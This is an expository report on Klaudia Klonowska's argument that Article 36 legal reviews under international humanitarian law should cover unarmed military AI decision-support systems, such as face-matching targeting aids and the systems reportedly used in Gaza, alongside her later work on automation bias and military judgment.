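# Klaudia Klonowska's case for reviewing "technologies of warfare", not only weapons

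## The law and the debate before 2021: weapons reviews and autonomous weapons

Armed forces use software to help decide whom and what to attack. International law obliges most States to check that new weapons are legal before using them, but lawyers disagree about whether this duty covers the software. For example, a program might compare faces filmed by a drone with a military database of known or suspected terrorists. If it finds a match, it recommends the person as a target, an officer approves the recommendation, and an aircraft drops an ordinary bomb. The bomb is plainly a weapon, so a State must review any new type before using it. The rules on attacks govern the officer's decision when it is made. The program picked out this person from everyone the drone filmed, but it does no damage itself, and it is much less clear that anyone must review it before it enters service.

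The face-matching example comes from the international lawyer Klaudia Klonowska. In a chapter of the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law* and a January 2022 post on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), she proposed that States review all "technologies of warfare", including unarmed systems that shape critical military decisions. She was arguing against a narrower reading of the law and against the diplomatic debate's years-long focus on autonomous weapons.

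### What Article 36 requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, restricts the weapons and tactics that the parties to a war may use. It also protects people who take no part in the fighting or have stopped fighting, such as civilians, the wounded and prisoners. Its main written sources are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their Additional Protocols of 1977. It also includes treaties on particular weapons and customary rules, which grow out of the general practice of States. Three principles matter most in deciding on an attack. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires commanders to take every feasible step to minimize civilian harm.

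Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a State party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether "its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or any other rule of international law that binds that State. It is one of the few IHL rules that also apply in peacetime. The idea has a precedent in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles. Its signatories planned to return to the subject as science improved armaments, and left that assessment to later agreement among governments. Under Article 36, each State conducts its own review and is not obliged to publish its findings.

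The four verbs cover every stage of procurement. Lawand (2006), in the ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, advises a State that makes its own weapons to start reviewing at the design stage, continue as prototypes are built and tested, and finish before it signs a production contract. A State that buys from abroad or off the shelf should finish before it signs the purchase agreement, and it cannot rely on the manufacturer's assurances or another State's review. "New" means new to the State, so a weapon that other armies have used for decades still needs a review when a State first acquires it. An existing weapon also needs a review after a modification that alters its function, or after the State joins a treaty that may affect the weapon's legality.

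It can be hard to decide when to review software. A State may develop surveillance software for its police and only later see a use for it in war. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, holds that the duty to review arises as soon as the State identifies the military use. Updates make the timing harder to decide. Buchan would require a fresh review only after a material change, such as when a program that passively defends a State's own networks gains the ability to pursue attackers into theirs. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require one. Other scholars and some States want reviews to continue throughout a system's service life. The two positions hardly differ for a rifle, but software that engineers retrain every few weeks could need one review under Buchan's approach and dozens under the other.

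The reviewer, who may be a single official or a standing committee, first decides whether the item falls under Article 36. If it does, the reviewer checks whether a specific rule bans or restricts it, as treaties do with chemical weapons and blinding lasers. If no specific rule applies, the reviewer turns to the general rules and asks whether the item would cause combatants unnecessary suffering, whether its users can direct it at a specific military objective and limit its effects, and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. Lawand adds a last test against the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience", phrases from the Martens clause. Buchan doubts that this is a separate test and reads the clause as an aid to interpreting the other rules.

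To answer these questions, the reviewer needs facts about the item in its normal or expected use, but does not have to foresee every possible misuse. Lawand's list of relevant facts reflects the kind of object reviewers usually examined. It includes the size of the wound, the likely mortality among victims, and the sensitivity of unexploded munitions. A face-matching program does not itself cause wounds, but the list also includes the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, which applies to the program with little change. The reviewer would ask how often the program identifies the wrong person, and under what conditions.

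A review can end in approval, approval with conditions, a demand for changes, or refusal. Lawand argues that the State should halt the development or purchase of a weapon if the reviewer finds that the law prohibits it. Conditions go into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures, where commanders will see them. Buchan gives the example of a driverless vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. Suppose that in tests it distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can then give commanders those limits as a checklist. The face-matching program could have similar conditions, such as a minimum image quality for any match an officer relies on. If Article 36 does not cover the program, an army might still test it for its own reasons, but the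 article would not oblige it to ask whether the program's errors lead to unlawful attacks.

The scope of the duty therefore depends on the words "weapon, means or method of warfare", which the Protocol does not define. According to Klonowska, the drafters left them open on purpose so that States could not escape the duty by giving a new tool a new name. How far "means" and "method" extend beyond weapons is disputed, and even the definition of "weapon" varied between countries. Among the national texts that Lawand collected, an Australian instruction of 2005 listed targeting devices as weapons, while a working group of the US Department of Defense proposed to count only components with a direct injuring or damaging effect. The face-matching program might count as part of a weapon under the Australian wording but would not under the American wording.

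Everyday usage encouraged the narrow reading. Lawand describes the scope of the review as very broad, covering weapons of all types and the ways forces use them, but then uses "weapons" as shorthand for the whole phrase to lighten the text. States and scholars commonly speak of the "weapons review". Klonowska objects to this label because it suggests that the treaty excludes unarmed items, although its text does not.

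### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

An AI decision-support system processes and filters information and gives people recommendations, for example on whom or what to attack. Force follows only if a person acts on the recommendation. The face-matching program supports a decision in this sense, since the officer can reject the match. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Its software controls more of the attack, because the weapon fires when the software classifies an object as a target.

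Militaries have used decision-support software for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, describe older programs that follow fixed rules, such as one that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same input. Newer systems use machine learning to extract statistical patterns from large data sets, and it is often hard to trace how they get from input to output. Armed forces can use them at many points before an attack, from identifying and tracking a possible target to estimating the effects of a particular bomb. A reviewer could check the range formula on paper, but a machine-learning system may perform well on its developers' data and badly in a place that looks different, so the reviewer needs to see test results and know where the tests took place.

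Buchan calls the division between software that supports decisions and software that makes them "rather crude", as networked equipment shows. In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland said that a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system should be reviewed as part of that system. Buchan applies similar reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system. Its software identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area, decides to engage it and adjusts the interceptor's course in flight. Because nothing interrupts the process between identification and interception, Buchan regards all of Iron Dome, including its software, as one weapon system.

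If an operator at a screen came between the prediction and the launch, much of the software could stay the same and make the same mistakes. But it would now be a tool that supports a human decision, and a State that reviews only weapons might leave it out. The argument for treating the two arrangements differently depends on the operator noticing the mistakes. If operators reliably do, little is lost by reading Article 36 narrowly, but if they mostly accept what the screen shows them, a reviewer who examines only the bomb misses the part of the system most likely to send it to the wrong place.

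### The UN expert group

The international debate before 2021 concentrated on autonomous weapons and took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The five protocols to this 1980 treaty cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby-traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and explosive remnants of war. States held informal meetings of experts on lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention in 2015 and 2016. By 2017 they were submitting papers to a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Its mandate, as its full name indicated, was limited to "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems".

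The documents Buchan cites show that legal reviews came up repeatedly in these talks. Israel, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, told the 2016 meeting that reviews were the best instrument for ensuring that a State uses only lawful means of warfare. The Netherlands and Switzerland submitted a paper on review mechanisms in 2017. By 2020 the talks had produced eleven guiding principles. In its comments on how to put them into practice, France recommended that States exchange information on their review procedures and define best practices together. A summary by the group's chairperson, published in 2021, recorded the United States' view that Article 36 does not reflect customary law and so does not bind States outside the Protocol.

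Nearly all of this concerned how to review a weapon that selects its own targets. The Dutch and the Swiss came closest to the question of unarmed software. Klonowska quotes their 2017 statement that what else, apart from weapons, should count as "means" and so require a review "is up for debate". The group was poorly suited to that debate. States had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, but they most often described it as a weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A program that recommends a target and leaves the attack to people does not fit that description, because it is not a weapon and a human intervenes. Klonowska points out that the word "lethal" in the name of these systems only repeats the emphasis on weapons. Nadibaidze and her co-authors similarly say that the global debate long focused on the "tail end" of targeting.

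The restriction had some logic. A treaty made up of protocols on mines, lasers and incendiaries is better suited to talks about a new kind of weapon than to talks about software that may run in an office far from the front. The mandate also didn't settle anything about Article 36, which bound its parties whatever they discussed in Geneva. But the restriction had an indirect drawback. States give an undefined treaty term much of its meaning by saying publicly how they understand it and acting accordingly, and public statements count for more than usual here because states conduct most reviews in secret. The Geneva talks gave governments a regular occasion to make such statements about autonomous weapons, but not about decision aids. Klonowska writes that decision aids "lack a suitable forum", which is a fair description of the talks up to 2021.

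Klonowska took up the subject as a doctoral researcher on DILEMA, a project on building international law and ethics into military AI that ran from 2020 to 2024 under the lawyer Berenice Boutin. The project examined in particular the subtle ways in which AI can reduce human agency (Asser Institute, *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*). Klonowska worked at the Asser Institute, a research centre for international law in The Hague, and at the University of Amsterdam, where she defended her doctorate on 18 March 2026. Her thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), draws on sixteen interviews, mostly with Dutch and American military practitioners, and on a stay at West Point, the US military academy, in the spring of 2024. She has since continued her research at Sciences Po in Paris (University of Amsterdam, 2026). She is also managing director of the Lieber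 Institute's *Lieber Manual on International Law Applicable to Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*, a guide for commanders and legal advisers that Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts lead. Drafting began in January 2025, and the Lieber Institute expects the work to run into 2027. At a Singapore meeting in April 2026, Watts said that the project had initially focused on lethal autonomous weapons, the UN group's subject, and had since expanded to other military AI, including decision-support tools (NUS CIL, *AI Manual Workshop*, 2026).

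## The 2021-2022 proposal: four criteria for what must be reviewed

Klonowska published her proposal in two versions. The longer one, *Article 36* (2022), went online as a research paper in March 2021, according to Völkerrechtsblog, and came out as a *Yearbook* chapter the following year. The shorter one is the ICRC blog post of 20 January 2022. Each gives four criteria for deciding which unarmed equipment States must review. The lists differ, so some systems could need a review under one but not the other.

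### How "means of warfare" came to cover more than weapons

Her argument starts from the lack of definitions for the three terms. If the drafters left them open to prevent evasion, lawyers should not narrow them by reading all three as words for weapons. McClelland (2003), in *The review of weapons in accordance with Article 36*, describes this kind of evasion, in which a State could interpret a weapon's characteristics so as to keep it out of a treaty's definition. He does not say that the drafters left the terms undefined to prevent this, so his example fits her account of their purpose but does not prove it. Open terms also need some limit, since no one proposes a legal review of everything armies buy, which McClelland says ranges "from beds to sophisticated weaponry".

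Lawyers commonly read "means and methods" as referring to weapons, where the "means" is the weapon and the "method" is the way forces use it. The ICRC's casebook quotes a definition that draws this distinction. Poison is a banned means because it is unlawful in itself, while turning a precise weapon on civilians is a banned method of using a lawful weapon. The face-matching program doesn't fit easily into either category, since it is not a weapon and runs before anyone uses one. Some lawyers still define "means" in a similar way. *Scenario 22*, a legal case study from CCDCOE, a NATO-backed centre on cyber defence, lists means such as machine guns, tanks and submarines, and defines a "weapon" as the part of such a system that does the damage.

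McClelland departed from this reading. He was a British Army lawyer who reviewed land equipment for the armed forces, though he wrote in a personal capacity. He proposed that "means or methods of warfare" include equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. His example was a mine-clearance vehicle, which injures nobody but opens a lane that an attack may depend on. Klonowska says he read "means" and "methods" separately from each other, but his article recommends reading them together and separates the pair from "weapon". The error has little effect on her argument, which relies only on the separation from "weapon". McClelland also placed tactics, procedures and rules of engagement outside Article 36.

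In 2017 the Netherlands and Switzerland left "means" open to debate but were more definite on "method". Buchan cites their paper for the view that a method is the "structural" use of a weapon or means, rather than the particular tactics troops adopt. His own example is high-altitude bombing.

In the same year a group of experts published the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations. Klonowska gives great weight to its Rule 110, which deals with the review of "cyber means of warfare". Malicious code may do harm indirectly, for example by changing a controller's settings so that a turbine runs too fast and breaks. She reasons that if Article 36 covers such code, it covers things that do harm only through a chain of effects. She excludes cyber espionage, which she regards as passive collection of information, but includes tools that can use what they collect to cause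 disruption.

The Manual is weaker support than this suggests. Expert manuals do not bind States, and Terry Gill asks how much weight such experts' views deserve in his editorial for the *Yearbook of International Humanitarian Law 2020* (2022), which also contains Klonowska's chapter. Buchan also notes that most of the Tallinn experts would accept advice from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command in place of a formal review. Klonowska adds that many States have followed the rule, which is stronger evidence because State practice carries legal weight.

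The cyber comparison is also imperfect because code, once launched, can take effect without further human decisions, whereas the face-matching program's recommendation leads to an attack only if an officer accepts it. Klonowska therefore has to show that the officer's decision does not break the causal link between the recommendation and the attack. She points to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and to de-skilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. An officer affected by either can still reject a match but rarely has independent grounds for doing so.

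She calls the result the "co-production of hostilities", meaning that people and technology together bring about an outcome that neither would bring about alone. The officer might never have picked this person out without the program, but was still needed for an aircraft to take off. Co-production explains why unarmed equipment can matter, but it is too broad to use as a test, since the attack also required jet fuel. Klonowska still needs criteria to distinguish the program from supplies such as fuel.

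Klonowska takes her name for the wider category, "technologies of warfare", from the ICRC, whose *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* uses "New technologies of warfare" as a heading for a discussion of cyber tools, autonomous weapons and AI. Because the phrase is a heading and not a legal category, it has no legal authority of its own. It is useful because it corrects the narrower label "weapons review", which even Gill's editorial applies to her chapter.

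Klonowska's "technologies of warfare" include not only software but also human enhancement, meaning biomedical technology that improves a soldier's physical or mental abilities. According to *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026), policy debates should deal with discrete systems and their intended uses, because asking whether "AI" as such is acceptable in the military is unproductive. The same objection could be made to a label as broad as Klonowska's, but her criteria meet most of it, since a reviewer applies them to one item and one intended use.

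### The two lists of criteria

The table condenses her wording and pairs the criteria in the order she gives them.

| Subject | *Yearbook* chapter | ICRC blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | Does the item make it a challenge to apply IHL? | Does a rule prohibit the item or its expected use, or could the intended use break one? |
| Role in decisions | Is it integral to military decision-making? | Will it be an integral part of critical decisions, such as targeting, and of a chain of effects that ends in harm? |
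| Effect | Does it have a significant impact on military operations? | Does it process information into something people can act on? |
| Purpose | Does it contribute to critical offensive capabilities? | Does the State intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities? |

The chapter's legality criterion is easier to meet than the blog post's. It would cover a program that gives no explanation for its matches, because this makes it harder for an officer to judge whether a person is a lawful target, even if nobody can point to a likely violation. In the blog post, Klonowska looks for a possible breach of any applicable international law, not only IHL, which is consistent with the text of Article 36.

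Whether software meets the criterion on decisions depends on where an army uses it as well as on what the software does. Klonowska accepts that an army might run a learning algorithm alongside its operations to improve the algorithm's accuracy, but she objects to building the same algorithm into targeting decisions before anyone has reviewed it.

The lists diverge most on effect. The chapter's "significant impact on military operations" could describe almost anything important, while the blog post's narrower criterion covers only items that interpret, translate or filter information before a person receives it. This criterion suits software better than human enhancement, which Klonowska mentions in the same post as a candidate for review. A drug that keeps pilots alert for thirty hours may change operations enough to satisfy the chapter's criterion, but it would fail the blog post's because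 it gives nobody any information. An implant that filtered what a soldier sees or hears could satisfy both.

The purpose criterion in the chapter echoes McClelland's "offensive capability". Under that criterion, a government that wanted to avoid reviewing software that recommends which incoming rockets to intercept could argue that the software is defensive. This argument is not strong, because IHL defines an attack as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The blog post's wording avoids the argument altogether, because a State plainly intends to use such software in hostilities.

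An early version of the chapter's abstract, in the Asser Institute's *New publication on Article 36 and AI Decision-Support Systems* (2021), lists the same four criteria. In the published version, Klonowska adds that she derived them from a detailed analysis of how States conceive of weapons, means and methods. If so, the criteria partly describe the law as States already understand it. But national definitions disagree, and a criterion about decision-making could not have come from the narrow American wording. She must have selected among States' views, and in the blog post she presents the criteria as a proposal.

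### A face-matching program, a camera and a supply planner

Klonowska's main example in the blog post is a facial-recognition aid that tends to misidentify certain women, so a small percentage of the targets it suggests are the wrong people. She does not apply all four criteria to it one by one, and she does not discuss supply software. The applications that follow are this report's interpretation of her test.

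No treaty bans face-matching software, so applying the legality criterion means checking whether its intended use could break a rule, which it could. Suppose the program compares 2,000 women from the affected group with the database in a week and wrongly matches one in a hundred. It would recommend about twenty uninvolved women as possible targets. Each would be a civilian whom the attackers must not attack, but she would look to the officer like any other match.

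The program meets the criterion on decisions if officers choose targets from its matches, but not if a separate team identifies every target from other evidence and engineers compare the program's results afterwards. It meets the criterion on information because it turns video into a name and a recommendation. Whether it meets the last criterion depends on the user's purpose, since an army that selects people to attack is conducting hostilities, but a border police force that checks travellers with the same software is not. When used for targeting, the program meets all four criteria, and the State should review it before use. The reviewer would then want error rates broken down by sex and filming conditions, because an average over all faces could hide the twenty women.

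The pictures from the drone's camera may be just as integral to the attack, and the army intends them for hostilities. But Klonowska gives a plain video feed as her example of something that only displays information, so the information criterion alone excludes the camera. That distinction is hard to rely on, because a thermal camera that outlines warm bodies, or one that draws a box around anything that moves, already filters what the operator sees. Klonowska quotes a report from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that would require a review of even a surveillance system if it "collects and processes information used in the targeting process". Under that formula, the camera that draws boxes probably needs a review, unlike an ordinary lens.

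A supply planner fails a different criterion. Suppose software forecasts how much fuel and food each unit will need and recommends which convoy should leave first. It processes data and gives people recommendations, so it passes the test that the camera fails. But it plays no part in deciding whom or what to attack, and Klonowska reserves the final criterion for items that support critical military decisions. If the army later used the software to recommend which bomb to assign to which target, it would become part of the targeting process and meet that criterion. Under the chapter's list, the planner is a closer case even without that change, because moving ammunition to the front contributes to offensive capability.

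Work on autonomy supports sorting equipment by function in this way. Conn et al. (2025), in *An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems*, observe that autonomy alone does not determine whether a system is problematic. Path planning for a robot is mostly uncontroversial, while facial recognition of possible human targets is deeply controversial. Some uses of AI in unarmed systems could also lead to unintended deaths.

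### Whether the criteria hold together

The legality criterion looks circular. Article 36 requires a State to determine whether using an item would be unlawful, but under the blog post's list, the State must already consider much the same question to decide whether to review the item. The difference in depth between the two inquiries partly answers this objection. McClelland recommends that lawyers advise as early as the concept stage and refine their advice as testing shows what the equipment can do. Similarly, a quick check for possible violations can lead to a full review based on test data.

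The problem is that a project manager may be the one who takes the quick look. McClelland describes project managers who change posts every two or three years and need regular reminders that legal reviews exist. A manager who believes the face-matching program is harmless because an officer approves each strike may never send it to a lawyer. It would be safer to use the other three criteria, which are mostly factual, to decide whether a review takes place, and to leave legality to the reviewer. The chapter's milder wording reduces the problem, since a manager can notice that a system makes the law hard to apply without having to predict a breach.

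It is also unclear how the criteria combine. In the chapter's abstract, Klonowska writes that a State should not deploy an item that meets "all four criteria" without carefully exploring its legality, which suggests that the list is cumulative. In the blog post, however, she says that a risk of violation is itself a reason for review, and then applies the criterion about decisions even to items "capable of fully complying" with the law. This seems to create two separate routes to review, one for items that raise an evident legal risk and another for items that matter to targeting. Her closing summary again joins the conditions with "and".

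The most charitable reading distinguishes what an item can do from what it will always do. The face-matching program can comply with the law when the pictures are sharp and an analyst checks each match, and it can contribute to unlawful attacks when they are blurred and nobody checks. It is therefore both capable of compliance and at risk of non-compliance, and Article 36 covers items even if their use would be unlawful in only "some" circumstances. On this reading the criteria can remain cumulative, but nearly every targeting aid meets the legality criterion, so it excludes very little. The two-route reading is worse because it would require review of any item whose use might break some rule of international law, including equipment with no role in hostilities, and the final criterion would then serve no purpose. It is therefore better to keep the chapter's cumulative rule.

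Klonowska's wish to include *indirect* influence does not conflict with McClelland's definition, which requires a *direct* impact, because he was describing the link between equipment and the strength of the force that owns it, while she is describing the link between equipment and the eventual harm. His mine-clearance vehicle is direct in his sense and indirect in hers, and so is a program that finds targets. For communications systems that collate and analyse information, McClelland told reviewers to establish whether a system has an offensive capability, partly by asking whether it will analyse target data. Similarly, according to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), software for automatic target recognition functions as a means of warfare whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre.

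This reply works for software that helps choose targets but is weaker for technology further removed from the attack. A weather model that planners consult before every air strike processes data, people act on its output, and a bad forecast could send a bomb off course. Klonowska could answer that the model informs the timing of an attack without suggesting whom to attack, or that reviewing it would take little time or money. Neither answer gives a general rule, and words such as "integral", "significant" and "critical" are vague enough that a reluctant government could easily refuse a review.

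The criteria also depend on intended use, whereas automation bias and de-skilling develop after deployment. An army may introduce the face-matching program as one source among several and find two years later that its analysts start every search with it, so that the program has become integral without any change to its code. The British defence ministry's policy, as Buchan quotes it, requires a further review after any change in a system's "use or capability". "Use" could cover this change if someone monitors how analysts use the program.

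That possibility affects which treaty term should be the basis for the duty. Buchan reads Klonowska's chapter as implying that decision-support systems can be means of warfare, but as concluding that what matters for Article 36 is that they are at least *methods*. In the blog post she emphasises "means", writing of "new means of warfare" that are hard to identify and including cyber tools among them. Since Article 36 covers both terms, a State would owe a review either way, but the reviewer would examine different things. If the program is reviewed as a means, the reviewer studies the program and its error rates, and can start while engineers are still building it. A review of the method examines an army's standing practice of choosing targets from algorithmic matches, including how long officers spend on each one. This second approach is better at detecting the drift towards reliance, and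 it does not depend on McClelland's "direct impact". However, McClelland excludes tactics and procedures, and a government could describe the officers' routine in those terms. The Dutch and Swiss idea of "structural" use offers a possible answer, because a practice that governs how an army selects its targets across a whole campaign is more than a tactic that one unit adopts for one operation.

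## From 2023 to 2026: how decision-support systems change military judgment

The face-matching program in Klonowska's proposal was an illustration, but by early 2024 she could point to systems that armies were reportedly using in Ukraine and Gaza. Her question also shifted from which equipment a State must review before using it to how the equipment affects its users' decisions. In an interview, the Asser Institute's *The calls for ‘human judgement’ in AI warfare* (2025), she dates her move from autonomous weapons to decision support to joining the DILEMA project, not to the two wars. But the wars supplied real cases, and by June 2024 she was urging scholars to study those instead of debating the future of AI in the abstract.

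### Reported systems in Ukraine and Gaza

Klonowska's Ukrainian case is a mild one. In November 2023 the press reported that Palantir, an American defence contractor, had given Ukraine's military its Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects machine learning to large language models and has a chat window. Users identify mined areas and plan how to clear them, according to *Designing for Reasonableness*, her February 2024 post on the Lieber Institute's blog, *Articles of War*.

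Gospel and Lavender, the decision-support systems that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reportedly used to find targets in Gaza, are closer to her 2022 example. In a second post, the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (June 2024), Klonowska writes that Gospel reportedly identifies objects and Lavender identifies people. In February she had written that Gospel tracked suspected Hamas operatives in real time, so even a specialist's understanding of the systems changed within four months.

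The most striking claim about them comes from *+972 Magazine*, which quoted an interviewee as saying that early in the war people spent as little as "20 seconds" on each target before authorizing a bomb. The IDF had not confirmed this. Israeli experts said that the two systems operate only at the "very preliminary stages" of creating and authorizing a target, but this is also commentary, not a statement by the military. Both accounts could be true, because officers can hurry through a procedure that includes several later checks. Outsiders would need to know how long those checks lasted, and Klonowska writes that as of June 2024 the IDF had not disclosed how long its review of a target took.

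### The reasonable commander

The proportionality test compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. International courts therefore leave commanders some discretion and ask whether a reasonable commander could have made the same decision. This "reasonable commander standard" does not appear in the Geneva Conventions, but courts use it to judge proportionality and other targeting decisions.

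Lawyers have usually understood the standard as describing a person, even when they disagreed about whose judgment should count. In 2000 a committee examining NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor pointed to commanders' doctrinal backgrounds, combat experience and national military histories. In 2015 Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen argued that only someone with solid operational experience can judge whether an attack was reasonable. Janina Dill replied that weighing lives against military gain draws on basic moral commitments and is not a technical military skill.

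Klonowska argues in her February post that reasonableness now comes from a network of people, software and procedures, and perhaps always did. The network includes the analysts, the design of their tools, the rules of engagement and the institution's goals. She builds on Asaf Lubin, who proposes holding intelligence analysts to the reasonableness standard, and on Shiri Krebs, who showed that aerial images influence how commanders perceive a target.

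The software influences judgment well before anyone recommends an attack. The data already has gaps, because satellites photograph an area only at intervals, drones have to land to recharge, and heavy rain interrupts voice recordings. A computer-vision program may then process thousands of photographs and show an analyst only the few in which it detects a missile vehicle. The analyst can reject any of these, but doesn't see the others and so has no occasion to question them. When recommendations come quickly, Klonowska adds, they create a sense of urgency and make ignoring one feel risky.

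A defender of the traditional standard could answer that staff officers have always filtered what commanders see, and that the law already judges commanders on the information they had at the time. Klonowska's best reply is that when software does the filtering, investigators may be unable to establish after an attack what information was available. They can ask a staff officer why a report never reached the commander, but it may be impossible to trace why a neural network selected one image over another, and outsiders may never get access to the data it selected from.

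Her account is more useful to the people who design and buy these systems than to a court deciding who is responsible, because a court cannot convict a network. She accepts that human judgment still matters for assigning responsibility, but calls it arguably insufficient to make decisions reasonable. She suggests that software offering several courses of action may encourage a commander to reflect and object, while software that produces a single answer is more likely to discourage this. This is plausible, although she cites no experiment that tests it. The options may also all rest on the same mistake. If the software has mistaken a family's house for a command post, a choice between bombing it at noon and bombing it at midnight does not correct the error.

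She also warns about accuracy and confidence rates, which a reviewer might rely on in an Article 36 review. Developers measure these rates in controlled conditions, and they are an imperfect guide to how a system performs once it evolves on data from a changing battlefield. She says such figures often legitimize the system and, by extension, the targets it produces. An officer who has heard that a program passed its tests has more reason to accept its next recommendation, even in a city where nobody has tested it.

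### People, technology and the argument over Gaza

Klonowska's June post surveys what experts wrote after the reports from Gaza and groups the experts by their starting point. Some start with human conduct and ask whether the people who approved attacks met their legal duties. Others start with the technology and ask whether something in these systems makes unlawful attacks more likely.

Much of the writing on human conduct concerns the time people spend assessing targets. Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan argue that the software is only the first step in gathering intelligence, and that operational, legal and intelligence authorities then examine each target separately and take the required precautions. Richard Moyes fears that shorter deliberation may turn people into "cogs in a mechanized process". Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey argue that nobody can take proper precautions without time to study the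 target, whether or not AI recommended it.

These experts also disagree about how freely an officer can reject a recommendation. Bo warns of automation bias. Mimran and his co-authors answer that under IDF procedures a commander can always disregard the software. But Mimran has written elsewhere that people are more likely to accept its recommendations under pressure. This weakens the reply considerably, because officers choosing targets in a war are usually under pressure.

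Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic argue that systems built for speed and scale will always make restraint difficult. Bianca Baggiarini points out that computer vision works worse where the categories it has to recognize are unstable or contested, as they are in Gaza. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds describe how errors compound when armies connect programs together, because a small flaw in one program's output skews the next program's work.

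Klonowska asks for more research of this second kind because she thinks the other approach can treat software as a "mere replacement" for people doing the same task. The two approaches overlap more than her sorting suggests, and Bo and Dorsey appear in both. But the difference affects what a State might do about a twenty-second review. The State can order officers to take longer if the fault lies in how they behave, but if it lies in a system bought for its speed, that order defeats the purpose of buying it. In her 2025 interview with the Asser Institute, Klonowska says a State that invests in faster operations is unlikely to add procedures that slow them down. She observes that States are instead working on "trust calibration" projects, which aim to make users reject the systems less often.

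She returned to the idea of replacement in a book chapter with Taylor Woodcock, a fellow researcher at the Asser Institute. According to the institute's summary of the chapter, *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Klonowska and Woodcock object to how supporters of military AI often argue that it will comply better with IHL because it is faster and more accurate than people. They say this argument treats people and machines as rivals when they work together, and that the interaction changes how armies select targets. Common measures of speed and accuracy can also create misleading expectations. They told van Turennout (2025), in *AI in the battlefield*, that even a system that performs well can have unintended consequences because of how people interact with it.

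Some comparisons are still useful despite their objection. An army deciding whether to adopt the face-matching program needs to know whether civilians would be safer with it. It could compare analysts who use the program with analysts who don't, under the same time limits, and count the mistaken attacks each group would have approved. Testing the program against an analyst working alone would miss the mistakes analysts make when they trust the program too much.

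### The engineers' choices

Klonowska says in the June post that both kinds of commentary on Gaza largely neglected the engineers. Someone had to decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" so that Lavender could be trained to recognize an operative's pattern of life. If the labelled group included clerks in a Hamas-run ministry who never fought, the system could recommend other people who live like clerks. An officer who checked such a recommendation against the system's own criteria would find that it met them.

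Engineers also help decide when performance is good enough. Klonowska gives the example of a system that is 90 percent accurate in testing, and asks whether that is enough for targeting. One cannot tell from the accuracy alone. Suppose a program examines 1,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters, and correctly classifies 90 percent of each group. It flags 45 fighters and 95 civilians as fighters, so about two-thirds of the people it flags are civilians. Whether to use it is as much a legal question as a technical one, but lawyers may not realize this if engineers report only the accuracy.

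The neglect is partly due, understandably, to the law, which places the main duties on commanders. Klonowska suggests that calling AI a "black box" also contributes, by drawing attention to calculations that nobody can follow and away from the people who chose the model, the data and the labels. Institutions often do not expect engineers to record those choices, which makes the systems more opaque than necessary. The 2022 proposal and the 2024 posts support each other here, because a legal review before deployment is an occasion to ask for that record. No lawyer has a duty to ask for it if Article 36 covers only the weapon itself.

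Many of the engineers work for private companies. In March 2026 Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that IHL applies to States, not directly to companies, although a company's design choices affect whether users can comply with the law. She mentioned the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, which had labelled Anthropic a national security risk on 27 February over usage restrictions the company had placed on its military contract (Sullivan, 2026, *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*). To Klonowska, the dispute showed how much influence such companies have and how little they knew about the ways the government would use their systems.

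### Techno-legal tinkering

For her doctoral thesis, Klonowska turned from published commentary to interviews with people who bring these systems into use. She conducted sixteen between January 2022 and August 2024. Her interviewees included the commander of Task Force 59, a US Navy unit that works with uncrewed vessels and AI; NATO's chief of data science and AI; and the head and deputy head of West Point's law department. Eight others are identified only as Dutch or American "military practitioners". All the interviewees worked for Dutch, American or NATO institutions, so the interviews are evidence of how those forces adopt AI, but not much evidence of how Israeli officers used Lavender. The thesis's full text is under embargo until 18 March 2028, according to the university's record. Until then, the public has her summary and the interviews she has given, which present the findings without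 most of the evidence.

The summary describes the adoption of AI as slow and difficult, contrary to the promise of quicker and better decisions. Training data seldom matches battlefield conditions, so developers keep modifying and retraining the models. Some software engineers do this at the front, correcting systems whose performance fluctuates. Klonowska calls the process "techno-legal tinkering" because she thinks it changes legal norms along with the software. Because people expect further improvements, today's errors look temporary. As commanders get used to working with uncertain systems, their view of what counts as a reasonable attack changes. She told the University of Amsterdam, "I think we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it".

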